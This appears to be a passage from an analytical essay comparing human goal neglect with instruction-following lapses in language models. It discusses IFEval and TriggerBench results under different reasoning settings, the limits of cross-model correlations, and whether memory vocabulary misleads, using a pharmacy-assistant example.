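In people, fluid intelligence correlates at .57 with accuracy on newly learned rules. A rough counterpart in models would be that more capable ones drop fewer instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* reports that, on the public IFEval test with reasoning switched off, Qwen3 satisfied every rule in 62.5% of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters, 75.1% at 8 billion and 76.2% at 32 billion. Additional size therefore helped at first and then hardly at all. Small models may have failed some rules because they were unable to follow them, rather than because they dropped them.

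TriggerBench shows how easily such comparisons mislead. Gemma3-27B gave more of the reminders that were due than GPT-4.1, which does better on most other tests. But Gemma also gave more unnecessary reminders, and it was worse at telling when one was due (d′ of about 1.1, against 1.4 for GPT-4.1).

Comparing one model at different levels of reasoning effort is more informative. Across all the tasks in TriggerBench, GPT-5.2 responded correctly in 69.3% of cases without reasoning, 81.7% at medium effort and 83.2% at high effort, so most of the benefit came with a moderate amount of reasoning. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving more of the reminders that were due, since the rate of unnecessary reminders hardly changed.

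With precise formatting, reasoning can do harm. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* compares the same models with reasoning switched on and off on all 541 IFEval prompts. Overall, the Qwen3 models did slightly worse with reasoning, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. That small average hides larger changes, because 10 to 20% of the prompts switched between success and failure. Rules that require counting or coordination across the whole reply tended to improve, and rules about exact form got worse:

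| Models | Planning rules | Exact-form rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, all replies | +5.3 | −8.5 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3, replies of similar length in both modes | +3.6 | −1.8 | +0.5 |
| Hunyuan, range over four models | +10.6 to +20.1 | −5.3 to −9.6 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

The figures are changes in percentage points when reasoning was on. For Qwen3, the contrast is partly circular, because the study grouped the rules after its results showed which ones had improved. Hunyuan, a separate family of models from Tencent, is a better test because the groups were already set, and all four of its models showed the same contrast. Much of the harm to exact form in Qwen3 seems to come from longer answers, which offer more chances for an error such as a stray comma. But the comparison between answers of similar length leaves out the replies that reasoning changed most, so it may understate the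 harm.

The pharmacy's closing line is one of the exact-form rules. More reasoning might help the assistant remember that a customer mentioned a penicillin allergy ten messages ago, but might also make it slightly worse at ending with the required words. No single factor here corresponds to fluid intelligence in people.

### Why a correlation across people is not one across models

Duncan's correlation between intelligence and goal neglect describes differences between people who learned the same rules. It doesn't show that making one person more intelligent would reduce their neglect, and it shows even less about the effect of thinking for longer. Raising a model's reasoning effort is an experiment on that model, so it gives stronger evidence of cause than the human correlation, but it tests the effect of longer reasoning rather than greater intelligence.

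Comparing many models comes closer to Duncan's design, but models are a poor substitute for a sample of people. Several of them often belong to the same family and share most of their training data. Newer models also tend to be larger, have more training in following instructions and accept longer texts. Almost any two things that have improved over time will therefore correlate across models, even if neither improvement caused the other.

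*Beyond Linear Decodability* gives a small example. It studied two models, one of which had received extra training in following instructions. The link between a readable instruction and success was stronger when the researchers pooled the two models' results than when they controlled for the model, so differences between the models had inflated the apparent link for individual instructions.

The small sample is a further problem. De Langis and colleagues report a correlation of .82 between a model's size and its memory span, but they tested only six models, in three families of two. Even if all six were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about .03 to .98. Six models are also too few to establish the researchers' suggestion that memory and control are unrelated in models. A proper counterpart to the human finding would need dozens of models with different origins, the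 same rules for each, and a recall probe to separate neglect from a failure to understand. It would also need a measure of general ability that didn't depend on following instructions, since a model that ignores the required answer format will do badly on almost any test.

### Does the language of memory mislead?

Calling a model's lapse "forgetting" suggests that the instruction is gone, when it is still in the context. "Attention" suggests a mind that can wander, and "capacity" suggests a store that fills up. Such words can lead people to assume a cause before anyone has investigated it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, describe a model's reminders after hard mathematics as a measure of its "spare cognitive bandwidth", although distance from the original remark could explain most of their result.

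The choice of words also affects the remedy. An operator who thinks the pharmacy's assistant has forgotten its rule will repeat the rule. If the assistant is copying its own earlier lapses, repeating the rule may not help, and it would be better to correct those replies. If the assistant is putting the customer's wish for a short answer ahead of the rule, the operator should say which takes priority.

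Mittal anticipates part of this objection by calling the lapses a "functional analog" of prospective memory failures and interpreting the effects of load only as behaviour. Mittal is less careful when discussing causes, comparing the model's hidden states to a person's failure to monitor for a cue. That comparison assumes the kind of mechanism that the experiment couldn't detect. De Langis and colleagues state plainly that they can't tell from their behavioural results what a model represents internally.

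One can accept that limit and still use the analogy. Xiang compares a language model to a black hole, which retains almost nothing of the matter that formed it, and uses the comparison to decide what to measure. No one would take the comparison literally, and none of Xiang's results depends on it. Psychological terms are riskier only because they are much easier to take literally.

Comparisons with people have also led to better experiments. Recall probes come from psychologists' practice of asking people to state the rule they have just broken, and conversations in which no reminder is due serve the same purpose as tests for commission errors. The analogy also makes predictions that could prove false. If adding ten unused rules about deliveries did not affect the pharmacy's closing line, even in a test large enough to detect a small effect, we would have much less reason to think that models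 have anything like Duncan's task model.
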